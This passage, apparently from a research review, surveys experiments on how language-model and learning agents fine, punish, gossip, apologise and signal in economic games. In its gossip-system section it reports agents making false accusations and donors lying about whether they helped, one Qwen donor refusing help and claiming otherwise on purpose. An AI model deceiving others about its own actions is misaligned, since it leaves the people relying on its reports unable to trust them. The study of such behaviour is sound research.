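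In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), an agent running Mixtral gave a similar reason for not punishing in the first round, saying that doing so might "initiate a cycle of retaliation". Everyone had contributed, so it had little reason to punish anyway. If agents already hold back fines because they fear retaliation, a complaint channel might give them a safer way to object without reducing the number of fines.

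### Harm to oneself and harm to others

A vengeful agent should react more strongly to being wronged than to seeing a stranger wronged. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested models in both situations. In one, the model had given 50 points to a partner who gave nothing in return. In the other, it saw one player take points from another. In both, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. The table shows how often each model did so in 100 trials.

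| Model | Punished a partner who gave it nothing | Punished a player who took from someone else |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 | 98 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79 | 100 |

None of these models punished more often on its own behalf than on a stranger's, and GPT-4o punished far more often on the stranger's. Vengeful models would do the opposite, but the two offences also differ. The selfish partner only failed to give, whereas the other offender stole. The fine also suited the theft better, because removing 30 points cancelled exactly what the thief had gained but left the selfish partner with 170 points and the model with 44.

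The tasks can't reveal antisocial punishment, because the only player the model could punish had always done something wrong. They also don't rule out deterrence as a motive for punishing, because the prompt described future interaction as uncertain.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on punishment. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less than their non-reasoning counterparts in both tasks. The DeepSeek reasoning model and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in reasoning mode punished selfish partners less often but thieves more often.

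Li and Shirado also asked the models for the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game. Five of the six models in the table would accept 10 points or less out of 100 on average, and DeepSeek-R1 would accept about 22. In Xiao and Houser's experiment with students, half of those who could not send a message rejected an offer of a fifth of the total. Most of the models would have accepted that share, so letting them send a free message could have replaced few rejections.

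### Agents that punish on instruction

Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, told their agents when to punish. Eight agents running Llama 3 70B played the diner's dilemma, in which people who split a restaurant bill equally are tempted to order the expensive meal. Some agents were told to order the cheap meal and punish anyone who didn't. "Moralists" also had to punish those who failed to punish. Other agents ordered the cheap meal but never punished anyone, and others ordered the expensive meal until somebody punished them.

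The agents followed these instructions reliably, which shows that a language model can carry out a punishment policy. Their compliance is not evidence about motive, because an agent can punish on instruction without wanting to deter or harm.

The simulation does show how punishment can spread. After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and copied the other's strategy with this probability:

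probability of copying = 1 / (1 + e^(own score − other's score))

An agent copied a strategy that had scored the same as its own half the time, and one that had scored two points more 88 per cent of the time. When punishers gave up 1 point to take 3 or 6 from the target, the punishing strategies drove out the defectors. When the researchers let the model choose the amounts, the defectors took over, in one case by the second meal.

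Agents punished one another by scolding, which also imposed a loss on the agent being punished. In the runs without fixed amounts, the loss was apparently too small to discourage defectors, which might suggest that scolding alone has little effect on agents like these. But the experiment had only six runs, one for each combination of starting strategies and punishment values, and chance could have decided the outcome because each run had just eight agents copying one another at random.

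### Agents that write their own rules

*Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) tested whether agents would make fines part of their own rules. The agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in 2025, and were placed in groups of six. Every ten turns, each agent could propose up to two changes to the rules, and the group adopted any that won a majority. Ten groups played a public goods game, ten gathered resources on a grid where they could attack or steal, and ten traded goods.

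None of the 30 groups adopted a rule that members should pay to punish one another. Niranjani and colleagues say that no group even proposed one, although their published count covers only adopted rules. The traders had no action for punishing each other, so the result depends on the other 20 groups.

Twenty-nine of the 30 groups adopted another kind of penalty, such as a 5 per cent penalty for contributing too little. They seem to have expected the system to impose these penalties, but the software did not, so the rules worked more like written disapproval of free-riding than like fines.

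Niranjani and colleagues suggest that a self-governing group is reluctant to authorise sanctions against its own members. The instructions may have contributed to this reluctance, because they told agents to consider whether each proposal would improve stability and cooperation, and a rule that sets members against one another does not sound as if it would.

The researchers also had a program search for good rules from outside the group. It repeatedly prompted the same model to rewrite the rules, tested them in the game and kept the versions that scored well. Under the three rules it found for the public goods game, agents should contribute all ten tokens, spend one token to punish a player who had contributed less, and announce each round that they would contribute ten. Groups with these rules scored 0.472 on a measure that combines wealth, survival and lack of conflict. Groups that wrote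 their own rules scored 0.376, and groups without rules scored 0.336.

The groups apparently did better because they obeyed the order to contribute everything, and probably not because of punishment itself. The appendix to *Internal vs. External* defines conflict in this game as the share of tokens spent on punishment, and it was zero in every run. The threat of punishment and the announcements, which are a cheap signal, may have helped, but the researchers did not test the three rules separately.

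The same rules lowered scores when the multiplier was 0.75 instead of 1.5, so every contributed token lost a quarter of its value. Groups under the outside rules kept contributing and scored 0.477, compared with 0.536 for groups that wrote their own rules and 0.513 for groups with no rules.

The groups without rules did not punish either, even though they had a selfish reason to. The game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent near the bottom could have saved itself by spending one token to make a rival lose three. If scoring by rank encourages harmful penalties, they should have appeared here. The model did engage in conflict on the grid, where groups without rules averaged 2.7 attacks or thefts per game, but a thief gains resources and an agent that pays to fine another does not.

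### Newer models

Nearly all of these models date from 2024 or 2025. No experiment that separates fines by target seems to have used a frontier model from 2026, and newer models may well behave differently. Unlike Teo's models, the 25 models in a benchmark by Affonso (2026), which Teo cites, stopped cooperating in the final round. An agent that stops cooperating because no rounds remain would also have no reason to pay for a fine in that round, unless harm was its goal. The final round would therefore be a better test for spite in newer models than it was in Teo's.

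Bin Tareaf's twelve models, some of them newer, are all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They played the public goods game with the same payoffs and the same harm-to-cost ratio of 3. Eight of eleven models contributed about as much as people in the first round, but no model matched people's contributions at the end of the game. A human-like first contribution therefore doesn't indicate that a model will respond to later events, such as a fine, as a person would.

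Models seem better at predicting social behaviour than at reproducing it. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions for 30 classic social experiments with the results when the models played the participants. The best model scored 0.847 for predicting the direction of an effect and 0.453 for reproducing it. A model could therefore correctly predict that complaints would reduce fines, yet keep fining as before when it played a participant.

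## Do cheap signals change how language-model agents cooperate and punish?

Most of the agents that could fine one another had no way to complain instead. Teo's agents, for example, could not send messages. No experiment seems to have tested whether language-model agents fine offenders less when they can complain to them instead. The closest one adds a short message to a game with fines. Others let agents gossip or apologise in games without fines, and another asks agents to report their emotions before deciding whether to punish.

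### A message before each round

In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, four agents running Mixtral, Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models played a public goods game with 20 tokens each per round. They could spend one token to take three from another player. In some games they could send the group a non-binding message. In the study's simpler game, the message was a single word that each agent broadcast before anyone acted. It is more like a promise than a complaint, although an agent could use it to object to the previous round.

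| Pot multiplied by | Messages | Share of tokens contributed | Average earnings over the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

At the usual multiplier of 1.6, agents with messages contributed more but earned less. The study attributes this to agents who announced that they would cooperate becoming targets for exploitation and punishment. But exploitation can't lower a group's average earnings, because before fines they depend only on its total contribution. Only fines or a shorter game could have caused the drop.

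The study does not report how much the agents fined each other, but their earnings allow a rough estimate. Agents without messages contributed an average of 9.6 tokens a round, which should have earned them 25.8 tokens a round, or 258 over the ten rounds that the rules describe. They actually earned 184, so fines cost each agent about 7.3 tokens a round. Agents with messages contributed 14.2 tokens a round and should have earned 285 over ten rounds. They earned 127.5, which would put the loss from fines at nearly 16 tokens a round.

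However, the games with messages may have been shorter. At a multiplier of 4, an agent in a group that contributes everything earns 80 tokens a round, or 800 over ten rounds. The agents with messages earned exactly 480, the total for six rounds without fines. The agents without messages earned more than is possible in six rounds, so their games must have lasted longer. If the games with messages also lasted six rounds at the lower multiplier, fines cost each agent 7.3 tokens a round, the same as without messages. So the messages either left fining unchanged or roughly doubled it, even though higher contributions should have given agents less reason to fine.

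At the higher multiplier, fines probably did fall, from about 7 tokens a round to none. But by then every agent was contributing all its tokens, so there was no free-riding to punish. Contributing also cost nothing in these games. With four players and a multiplier of 4, an agent gets back one token for each token it puts in the pot, so a promise to contribute is easy to keep.

Some of the fines may have hit agents that had done nothing unusual. In another part of the study, a Qwen agent playing without messages noted in its reasoning that others had punished it heavily although it had contributed about as much as they had. It then contributed nothing in the last round. With messages, it could have complained while there were still rounds to play.

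Messages had their clearest effect in the simpler game, a stag hunt. Each of four agents earns 10 points if all of them hunt the stag, and an agent that hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the others do. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages but cooperated 96.7 per cent of the time with them, usually after broadcasting the word "stag". A promise to hunt the stag is believable because no agent gains by breaking it if the others keep theirs, whereas a free rider does gain in a public goods game at the usual multiplier. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) also adds non-binding messages to games with different incentives to defect, but its agents cannot fine each other.

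### Apologies and complaints

A complaint can serve as a warning only if agents' messages help others predict what they will do next. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, tested this with apologies, using more recent models than the other experiments here. They told two copies of the same model how a round of the Prisoner's Dilemma had ended, for example that one had defected while the other cooperated. Each copy could apologise in up to 30 words. Each then saw whether the other had apologised, and in what words, before choosing whether to cooperate in the next round.

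Claude Opus 4.8 apologised even when both sides had cooperated. Mistral Large 3 apologised after its partner had exploited it, and then defected even when the partner cooperated.

In a second experiment, an agent could add compensation to its apology by accepting a larger penalty, which reduced its partner's penalty by the same amount. After one side defected, apologies with compensation led to mutual cooperation between two copies of GPT-5.5 and between two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not between copies of Claude or Mistral. The compensation was somewhat nominal, because the experiment ended after the next choice and the adjusted penalties affected nothing else. Ufeoshi and colleagues didn't include a punishment stage, so we don't know whether an apology would have spared the offender a fine.

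Agents complain even when no experimenter asks them to. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, where some posts consist of commands for minting digital tokens. *MoltNet* (2026) looked at other communities on the site that discussed these posts. It found at least one complaint in 21 of the 30 communities that had received such posts and in 30 of the 60 that hadn't. With so few communities, the difference could be due to chance. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts with risky instructions were more likely than posts with other instructions to attract replies that enforced a norm. Both studies suggest that agents would use a complaint channel, but neither included a costly penalty that complaints could have replaced.

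### Gossip that later partners can read

Complaining to third parties can have much larger effects. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, built a gossip system called ALIGN and tested it on eight language models. In its main game, nine agents decide whether to help one another:

1. The software pairs two agents and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can pay 1 unit to give the recipient 5, or do nothing.
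2. The recipient sees what the donor did and writes a public message about it, in one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism.
3. The message goes into a permanent log. Before deciding whether to help a new partner, later donors can read what others have written about it.

After each round, donors and recipients swap roles and get new partners. No pair meets twice, so an agent can't return a favour or take revenge directly.

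The message is free to send and does no harm by itself, but a later donor who reads it may refuse to help its target. Refusing deprives the target of 5 units and saves the donor 1, so the donor profits from enforcement, whereas an agent that imposes a fine has to pay for it.

Zhu and colleagues work out when this threat is strong enough to make helping worthwhile. Let c be the cost of helping (not of punishing, as elsewhere), b the benefit to the recipient, and γ the weight an agent gives to a payoff one round later. At γ = 0.5, for example, a unit in the next round is worth half a unit now. Suppose all recipients report truthfully, and donors help anyone with a clean record and never help anyone whose record shows a refusal. An agent that always helps pays c this round, receives b in the next, pays c in the one after, and so on:

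value of helping = −c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

An agent that refuses to help avoids losing c now but never receives help again, so refusing is worth zero. Helping is therefore at least as good when γb ≥ c, or γ ≥ c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2, and always helping is worth about 198 units at γ = 0.99 and 2 units at γ = 0.5, but loses about half a unit at γ = 0.1.

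Above the threshold, cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its behaviour alone. If every donor ignores the log, a good record brings no benefit, so no agent has a reason to donate to earn one. In theory, then, gossip can sustain cooperation but isn't guaranteed to. If the agents know which round is the last, universal defection is the only equilibrium.

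In theory, recipients also have little reason to be honest, because in the cooperative equilibrium their future earnings don't depend on what they write. A spiteful recipient could ruin a generous donor's record without lowering its own future earnings.

In the main experiment, γ was 0.99. Zhu and colleagues told the agents that the game would continue indefinitely, but stopped it after 36 rounds. They also tried replacing the written messages with a 1 or a 0. In one version, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, nobody told them what the numbers meant. The table shows how often donors helped, averaged over five runs.

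| Model | No gossip | Written gossip | 1 or 0, meaning agreed | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 47% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 81% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 99% | 20% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% | 56% | 3% |
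| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 19% |

Written gossip increased helping in all eight models, but probably for different reasons. DeepSeek in reasoning mode never helped at γ = 0.1, helped 80 per cent of the time at 0.5, and always helped at 0.99. For o4-mini, the rates at the same values were 1, 97 and 98 per cent. Both models behaved as the theory predicts, as if they helped to avoid losing future help. GPT-4o mini helped every time at γ = 0.1, where helping isn't in an agent's interest, and 96 per cent of the time in a game with a known last round. Gossip may have prompted this model to behave politely without giving it a strategic reason to help.

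The prompts also explained how to look for an equilibrium, and this explanation could have shown the models what to do. When Zhu and colleagues removed it, DeepSeek in reasoning mode and o4-mini still helped every time.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a 1 or a 0 can't fully replace written judgements, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that agents need to know what a signal means. Averaged over the eight models, donors helped 86 per cent of the time with written gossip, 77 per cent with numbers whose meaning they knew, and 43 per cent with unexplained numbers. The gap between 86 and 77 comes mainly from models whose results varied a lot between runs. Qwen's rates of 69 and 36 per cent, for example, have standard errors of 24 and 14 points. So a designer who adds disapproval points for language-model agents should at least tell them what the points mean.

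Written messages may still have an advantage when a donor refuses to help a known defector. A 0 makes the donor look like a defector too, while a written message can include the reason for the refusal, so later readers know why it refused.

The same system had mixed results in other settings. In a simulated market where buyers reviewed sellers, DeepSeek in reasoning mode supplied high-quality goods 11 per cent of the time without reviews and 99 per cent with them. In an investment game, Kimi-K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

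### Liars and persistent defectors

Gossip can enforce a rule only if agents act on accurate reports and disregard false ones. Zhu and colleagues first added an agent that always refused to help and never sent messages. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated.

Zhu and colleagues then added two agents that never helped, but praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the two liars. The researchers say the more capable models compared the public reports with their own experience and discounted the false ones.

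Some of the ordinary agents also wrote false reports. After one donor helped, a Qwen agent announced that the donor had defected, condemned the defection, and advised others not to cooperate with that donor. A Gemini agent thanked a defector for cooperating. These may have been mistakes, but a false accusation can lead others to withhold help from its target in future, whatever the reason for it.

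Cooperation suffered more when donors could publish their own account, true or false, alongside the recipient's. DeepSeek in reasoning mode still helped every time and o4-mini 94 per cent of the time, and both were honest in at least 97 per cent of rounds. But helping fell from 94 to 15 per cent with Llama, from 73 to 22 with Kimi, and from 69 to zero with Qwen, and donors running these three models were honest less than half the time. One Qwen donor reasoned that conflicting accounts would leave later readers uncertain, so it refused to help and claimed to have helped.

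Zhu and colleagues describe this as evidence that the system is robust, because donors still helped at least 71 per cent of the time with five of the eight models. With the other three, letting the accused reply removed most or all of the benefit of gossip. This is a problem for designers because a right of reply is an obvious safeguard against false accusations.

ALIGN tests whether messages can enforce cooperation cheaply. It can't show whether they reduce spiteful penalties, because its agents can't fine each other. It also leaves unclear why a donor refuses to help a known defector. The donor may want to deter others, save a unit, or see the defector lose. The system may even suit a spiteful agent, since refusing instead of helping improves its payoff relative to its partner's by 6 units. Zhu and colleagues leave combining gossip with costly sanctions to future work. An experiment that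 did so would have to count lost help as well as fines, because agents might fine less but refuse more, and do just as much harm.

### Exclusion, reputation and paying to look trustworthy

In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, Cross, Haber and Yamins (2025) had GPT-4o agents play a public goods game in groups of four, with new partners every round. In one condition, agents could send an anonymous note about a group member to that member's next partners. In another, they also had a more direct way to act on gossip: they could vote anonymously to exclude someone. An agent with two votes against it missed the round and earned nothing.

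Contributions were higher with gossip than without it, and exclusion raised them further. But exclusion had this effect only after the researchers added a prompt asking each agent for the best way to maximise its long-term earnings. They wanted to simulate people, so they kept adding components to the agents until the results matched an earlier human experiment. The effect of exclusion is therefore weak evidence of how GPT-4o agents would behave without that prompt. As in ALIGN, there were no fines for gossip to replace.

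A separate experiment by Cross and colleagues did include a fine. An observer saw one player keep $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that player. Before the researchers gave the agents different personalities, every agent punished. Once they had personalities, agents punished less often when told their decision would stay private, though many still did. When the decision was public, later partners who had been prompted to think about the observer's character trusted punishers with 22 per cent more money.

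Some of these fines therefore seem to have been a way to look trustworthy. A free complaint would probably serve that purpose poorly, because any agent can send one, whereas paying $2 shows some willingness to give up money for a norm. Complaints could more plausibly replace the private fines, since the agents that imposed those fines were not trying to impress later partners.

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built a full reputation system in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Their agents gossip, keep written assessments of themselves and others, and decide whom to stay connected to. The main comparison adds all of these features at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of gossip. Removing any single component lowered cooperation, which suggests that gossip contributes something, but part of its effect may come from agents cutting ties with those they hear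 bad gossip about.

Their agents also preferred to share positive gossip. Similarly, in ALIGN's main game, the chat models mostly wrote neutral comments about defectors, while the reasoning models criticised them. So agents that are given a way to complain may not use it, and if they mostly use it to praise each other, it is unlikely to replace many fines.

### Reports that the offender never sees

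The remaining kind of signal is a private report that nobody else receives. *Outraged AI* found that private reports increased punishment, though they might be expected to reduce it if agents punish to vent something like anger.

The study compared 1,159 people with 4,068 agents, 1,017 for each of four models. Each agent received the age, gender and psychological profile of a real participant. It played the observer, who can pay to wipe out a divider's earnings, and judged 60 splits of 30 points, ranging from 15 each to 20 for the divider and 10 for the other player. In one condition, observers rated how positive or negative they felt, and how intensely, on scales from −100 to +100 before making each decision. In the other, they made the decision without rating their feelings first.

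Reporting an emotion roughly doubled the odds that a person would punish. By the study's estimates, a person who would otherwise have punished half the time would do so about 66 per cent of the time after rating their emotion. From the same starting point, the figure was about the same for o3-mini (67 per cent) and higher for DeepSeek-R1 (85 per cent), DeepSeek-V3 (92 per cent) and GPT-3.5 (99 per cent).

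The models were also harsher on small inequalities. People punished more as the split became more unequal, while the models punished much more often as soon as it moved from 15 and 15 to 16 and 14, and further inequality made little difference. A divider who took one extra point could therefore lose all 16. People punished less as punishing became more expensive, but cost had less effect on the models, and GPT-3.5 punished more when the cost was higher. Asking the models for an emotion rating made them more likely to punish even small inequalities and further weakened the effect of cost.

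This harshness isn't clearly spite, because the models largely spared dividers who had split the points equally. But if price has little influence on these agents, making fines more expensive may not restrain them much.

People punish less when they can address the offender. Xiao and Houser found this with written notes, and Philippsen and colleagues found it with ratings and emojis. The most obvious difference from *Outraged AI* is that participants believed their partner would see what they reported. The two ratings in Philippsen and colleagues' first experiment were almost the same as those in *Outraged AI*. When reports were private, in their second experiment, the reduction disappeared and people became slightly more inclined to punish anyone. This roughly fits the results of *Outraged AI*, in which people also reported privately and punished more.

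Timing is a less likely explanation, because people in both studies reported their feelings before deciding whether to punish. It may matter more for the comparison with Dickinson and Masclet, whose participants spent five minutes on their reports and had time to calm down.

The task is harder to rule out as an explanation. The observers in *Outraged AI* had lost nothing, whereas people in the other experiments were reacting to how someone had treated them. The observers also had to choose between no penalty and total loss for the offender, while Philippsen and colleagues' participants could choose a small fine if they were only mildly annoyed.

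In language models, the increase may have nothing to do with emotion. Once a model has written a strongly negative number about a split, that number is in its prompt, and punishing is the decision that fits it best. Any request to judge the split might have the same effect. *Outraged AI* tested a neutral task only with people, who worked out two sums and marked the answers on the same grid. Doing the sums didn't change how much they punished, and participants who reported emotions punished more than those who did the sums. That difference is less certain than its p-value of 0.0004 suggests, because the test seems to have treated all 1,420 decisions as independent, although each person made ten.

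The agents' personality profiles may also have contributed to the effect. Each profile included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice, so a model asked about its feelings may have been acting out an indignant character. The effect could be smaller among agents without such profiles.

A small change to this experiment would show whether language models punish differently when the divider sees their rating. The researchers could tell one group of agents that the divider will see their rating, tell a second group that nobody will, and ask a third an unrelated question that takes as much text to answer. If the models punish partly to make their disapproval known, the first group should punish less than the second. If writing a rating commits a model to punishing, both groups should punish more than the third. Letting agents choose the size of the fine would also show whether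 those that still punish in the first group choose smaller fines than those in the second.

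## What happens when agents can sanction or signal while they learn?

An agent that learns by trial and error loses reward as soon as it fines another agent, but benefits only if others behave better later. The fined agent also has to work out which of its actions caused the loss.

Suppose an agent in the four-player public goods game spends 5 tokens to take 15 from a free rider. If the free rider then contributed all 20 tokens in the next round, the punisher would receive 8 tokens from the pot and come out 3 ahead. But learning algorithms usually change behaviour in small steps. If the fine makes the free rider 1 percentage point more likely to contribute in every later round, the punisher gains only 0.08 tokens a round. An agent that values each round at 90 per cent of the one before would value all these gains at 0.72 tokens, less than the 5 it spent, so it learns to stop fining. The other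 two members gain just as much from the fine and pay nothing, which researchers call the second-order free-rider problem.

A fine of 15 tokens outweighs the free rider's gain of 12 only if free riders are at least 80 percentage points more likely than contributors to be fined. Untrained agents fine more or less at random, so at first the fines give nobody a reason to contribute.

### Paying agents to punish

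A designer can solve the punisher's half of the problem with a subsidy. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested how large the subsidy has to be. Five agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, for ten rounds with each partner, and repeated this 2,000 times. After each round, an agent could give up 10 points to take 3 from another. If the target had just defected, the software gave the punisher back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

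When agents lost 3 points for punishing defectors, no population learned to punish, and all of them ended up defecting. Every population learned to cooperate when agents gained 2 points for punishing instead.

Dasgupta and Musolesi also varied who could punish. In some populations partners could punish each other, in some an uninvolved agent could, and in others both could. The table describes the populations in which punishing defectors was profitable.

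| Who could punish | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | Lowest | Highest | Widespread at first, then disappeared |
| Uninvolved agents | Higher | Lower | Least common at first, but never disappeared |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Never disappeared |

In populations where partners punished each other, they punished cooperators so often in about the first 140 repetitions that cooperating brought little advantage. But they also met many defectors, which gave them plenty of chances to learn which targets were profitable to punish. Cooperation rose sharply after about 350 repetitions, and punishment then fell to the lowest level of any population. Punishing less saved points but left about a tenth of the agents defecting. Where uninvolved agents punished, cooperation rose quickly, and Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest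 that the agents therefore met too few defectors to learn which targets were profitable.

The early attacks on cooperators were random actions by untrained agents. They did not last because the software rewarded agents only for their own points, and punishing a cooperator meant giving up 10 points to take away 3, a harm-to-cost ratio of 0.3. Their disappearance therefore does not show that training cures spite.

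The software also kept a public reputation score for each agent, adding 1 for cooperating and 2 for punishing a defector, and subtracting 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator. In half of the populations, agents used these scores to choose their partners. They learned to pick cooperators almost every time, and partner choice raised cooperation a little in populations where partners did the punishing. But even when agents could be chosen for their scores, none learned to punish at a net loss of 3. In a separate test without punishment or partner choice, agents that could see the scores and their partner's last move all ended up defecting.

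Defection spread when agents could see the target's score while deciding whether to punish. The subsidy depended only on the target's latest move, so the longer record in the score was probably a distraction. The score is also ambiguous, because an agent that defects and then punishes another defector gains 1 point overall, the same as an agent that cooperates and punishes nobody.

### Practice on a harmless rule

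Agents that learn whom to punish by encountering offenders might learn better when there are more offences. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, using groups of eight agents that gathered berries worth 4 points each. One kind of berry was poisonous. Starting 100 time steps after an agent ate one, each berry it ate was worth only 1 point. The delay made it hard for agents to tell which berry had caused the loss.

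Some groups had a rule against eating a poisonous berry. Eating one marked the agent with a change of colour that the others could see but it could not. Any agent could fire a beam that took 20 points from itself and 35 from its target. If the target was marked, the software gave the punisher 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Other groups also had a second rule, against eating a harmless berry.

Agents without a rule never learned to avoid the poison. Agents with a rule first stopped hitting unmarked neighbours, then became better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to avoid the forbidden berries. Compliance came last because an agent can't learn that eating a berry brings punishment until others reliably punish it for doing so.

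The harmless rule sped this up. Agents need the same skill to chase an offender and aim the beam whatever the offence, so punishing violations of the harmless rule gave them practice in enforcing the useful one. Groups with both rules punished more at the start and later spent less time poisoned. Eventually they ate fewer forbidden berries than groups with one rule, even though they had twice as many forbidden kinds. But each punishment of a marked agent lowered the group's total score by 20 points, and groups with both rules earned more than groups with one only in the middle stages of training.

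Köster and colleagues also compared 15 populations trained with only the useful rule. Those that punished more early on spent less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among populations trained with both rules, the correlation was −0.50 and just missed statistical significance.

The change of colour works like a free and always accurate report of an offence. It increased punishment at first, because it showed agents which neighbours they could profit from punishing, and reduced it later, when there were fewer offences. Measuring the effect of such a signal early in training could therefore give the opposite result from measuring it at the end. The result also depends on how the designers reward the agents. Hitting an unmarked neighbour widened the attacker's lead over it by 15 points, so agents rewarded for beating their rivals would have had a reason to keep hitting unmarked neighbours.

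### Fines that stop when they fail

Rewarding agents for punishing can lead them to punish indiscriminately. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods in a game where two agents collect coins. An agent earns 1 point for each coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. One method gave agents a bonus for punishing, and both agents punished everything the other did and never learned to collect coins. This would look like spite to an observer, but the agents were punishing only to get the bonus. Dasgupta and Musolesi, and Köster and colleagues, avoided the problem because their software identified who had broken a rule and rewarded agents only for punishing rule-breakers.

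Tang and colleagues propose a method without a bonus, in which a formula decides the fines:

1. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would reduce its own reward the most. The network gives every possible action a probability, and any action with an above-average probability counts as a defection.
2. The worst action draws the full fine, and milder defections draw a part of it. In a version of the public goods game with four possible contributions, keeping everything drew the full fine, two partial contributions drew 79 and 70 per cent of it, and a full contribution drew none.
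3. The agent starts by fining every defection. It then lowers the probability of a fine by the share of past periods in which defections did not fall. If fines failed in four periods out of ten, it fines 60 per cent of defections.

The agents never have to discover that fining pays, because the formula makes them do it. They only learn how to play when others will fine them. Suppose n agents each hold e tokens, the software multiplies contributions by r and divides them equally, and each of the others takes h from a free rider. Contributing is then worthwhile if:

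er/n + (n − 1)h > e

With five agents, one token each and a multiplier of 3, this becomes 0.6 + 4h > 1, so any fine above 0.1 should be enough. The price of fining doesn't appear in the condition because an agent pays it whether or not it contributes. But in the simulations, the price mattered when fines were small. At h = 0.2, agents cooperated fully only if fining cost 0.4 or less. At h = 0.3 and above, they cooperated fully at every price tested, up to 1.4.

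Tang and colleagues then compared their method with seven others in four more complicated games, at a harm-to-cost ratio of 1. Their method produced the highest group reward in all four. Most of the other methods let agents punish but left them to learn when, and those agents generally failed to learn anything useful. D3C, the closest competitor in three of the games, has agents share in one another's rewards. The next table shows how group rewards changed when the researchers removed parts of their method.

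| Version | Coin game | Snow clearing | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained prediction network | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Fines every defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Badly aimed fines were nearly useless. Reducing ineffective fines made almost no difference, since the other agents soon stopped defecting anyway. The rewards in the table exclude losses from fines, so any savings would not appear there. The reduction did matter against opponents programmed to always defect, because the complete method gradually stopped fining them, while the version that fined every defection continued.

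Dropping fines that change nothing is consistent with deterrence rather than spite, so a rule like this could limit the damage in a feud. But where agents compete, the method could punish a rival's honest success, because it treats anything that lowers the punisher's own reward as a defection. It can also fine a trivial offence as heavily as a serious one, because the worst available action always draws the full fine, however minor it is.

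### Announcing a fine

None of these learning agents could warn anyone. *Making an Example* (Cimpeanu and Han, 2020) studies warnings in an evolutionary model, where individuals tend to copy others who score higher instead of learning from their own rewards. They play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 2 and the other player scores -1. Punishers cooperate, and give up c points to take h points from anyone who defects against them.

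Cimpeanu and Han add two strategies. A signalling punisher gives up a further θ of its payoff to advertise each punishment. A fearful defector cooperates with any punisher whose signal it has received and defects against everyone else.

The signal does not help punishers against defectors who ignore it. With c = 1 and h = 3, ordinary punishers outscore defectors once they make up more than half of the population. If signalling takes a further θ = 1 from their payoff, they need to make up more than 60 per cent. Signalling therefore makes their position worse. Cimpeanu and Han describe the higher figure as an advantage for signalling punishers, but their own payoffs contradict this.

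Fearful defectors change this. Against a signalling punisher they earn 1 by cooperating, while an ordinary defector earns 2 − h. They therefore do better than ordinary defectors whenever the fine is larger than 1. Signalling punishers in turn do better than fearful defectors, who get nothing from one another. If punishers are rare and the population consists of the two kinds of defector, the punishers can spread once the share of ordinary defectors falls below:

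1 / (2 + c + θ)

That is a quarter when c and θ are both 1, and about a third when the signal is almost free (θ = 0.01).

The signal also replaces many fines. Suppose 50 signalling punishers and 50 fearful defectors all meet one another. Each punisher fines the first defector it meets and signals that it has done so, and the other 49 defectors then cooperate with it. Without the signal, it would have to fine all 50.

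In simulations with 100 players who could announce punishment at almost no cost, about 70 per cent of behaviour was cooperative when punishment did more than 1.5 times as much harm as it cost the punisher. Without signals, punishment raised cooperation only when this ratio was above 3. Signalling kept cooperation close to 50 per cent even when punishing cost more than the harm it did. It reduced cooperation only when punishment was very efficient and signals were costly. Costly signals could also lower average payoffs even when cooperation rose.

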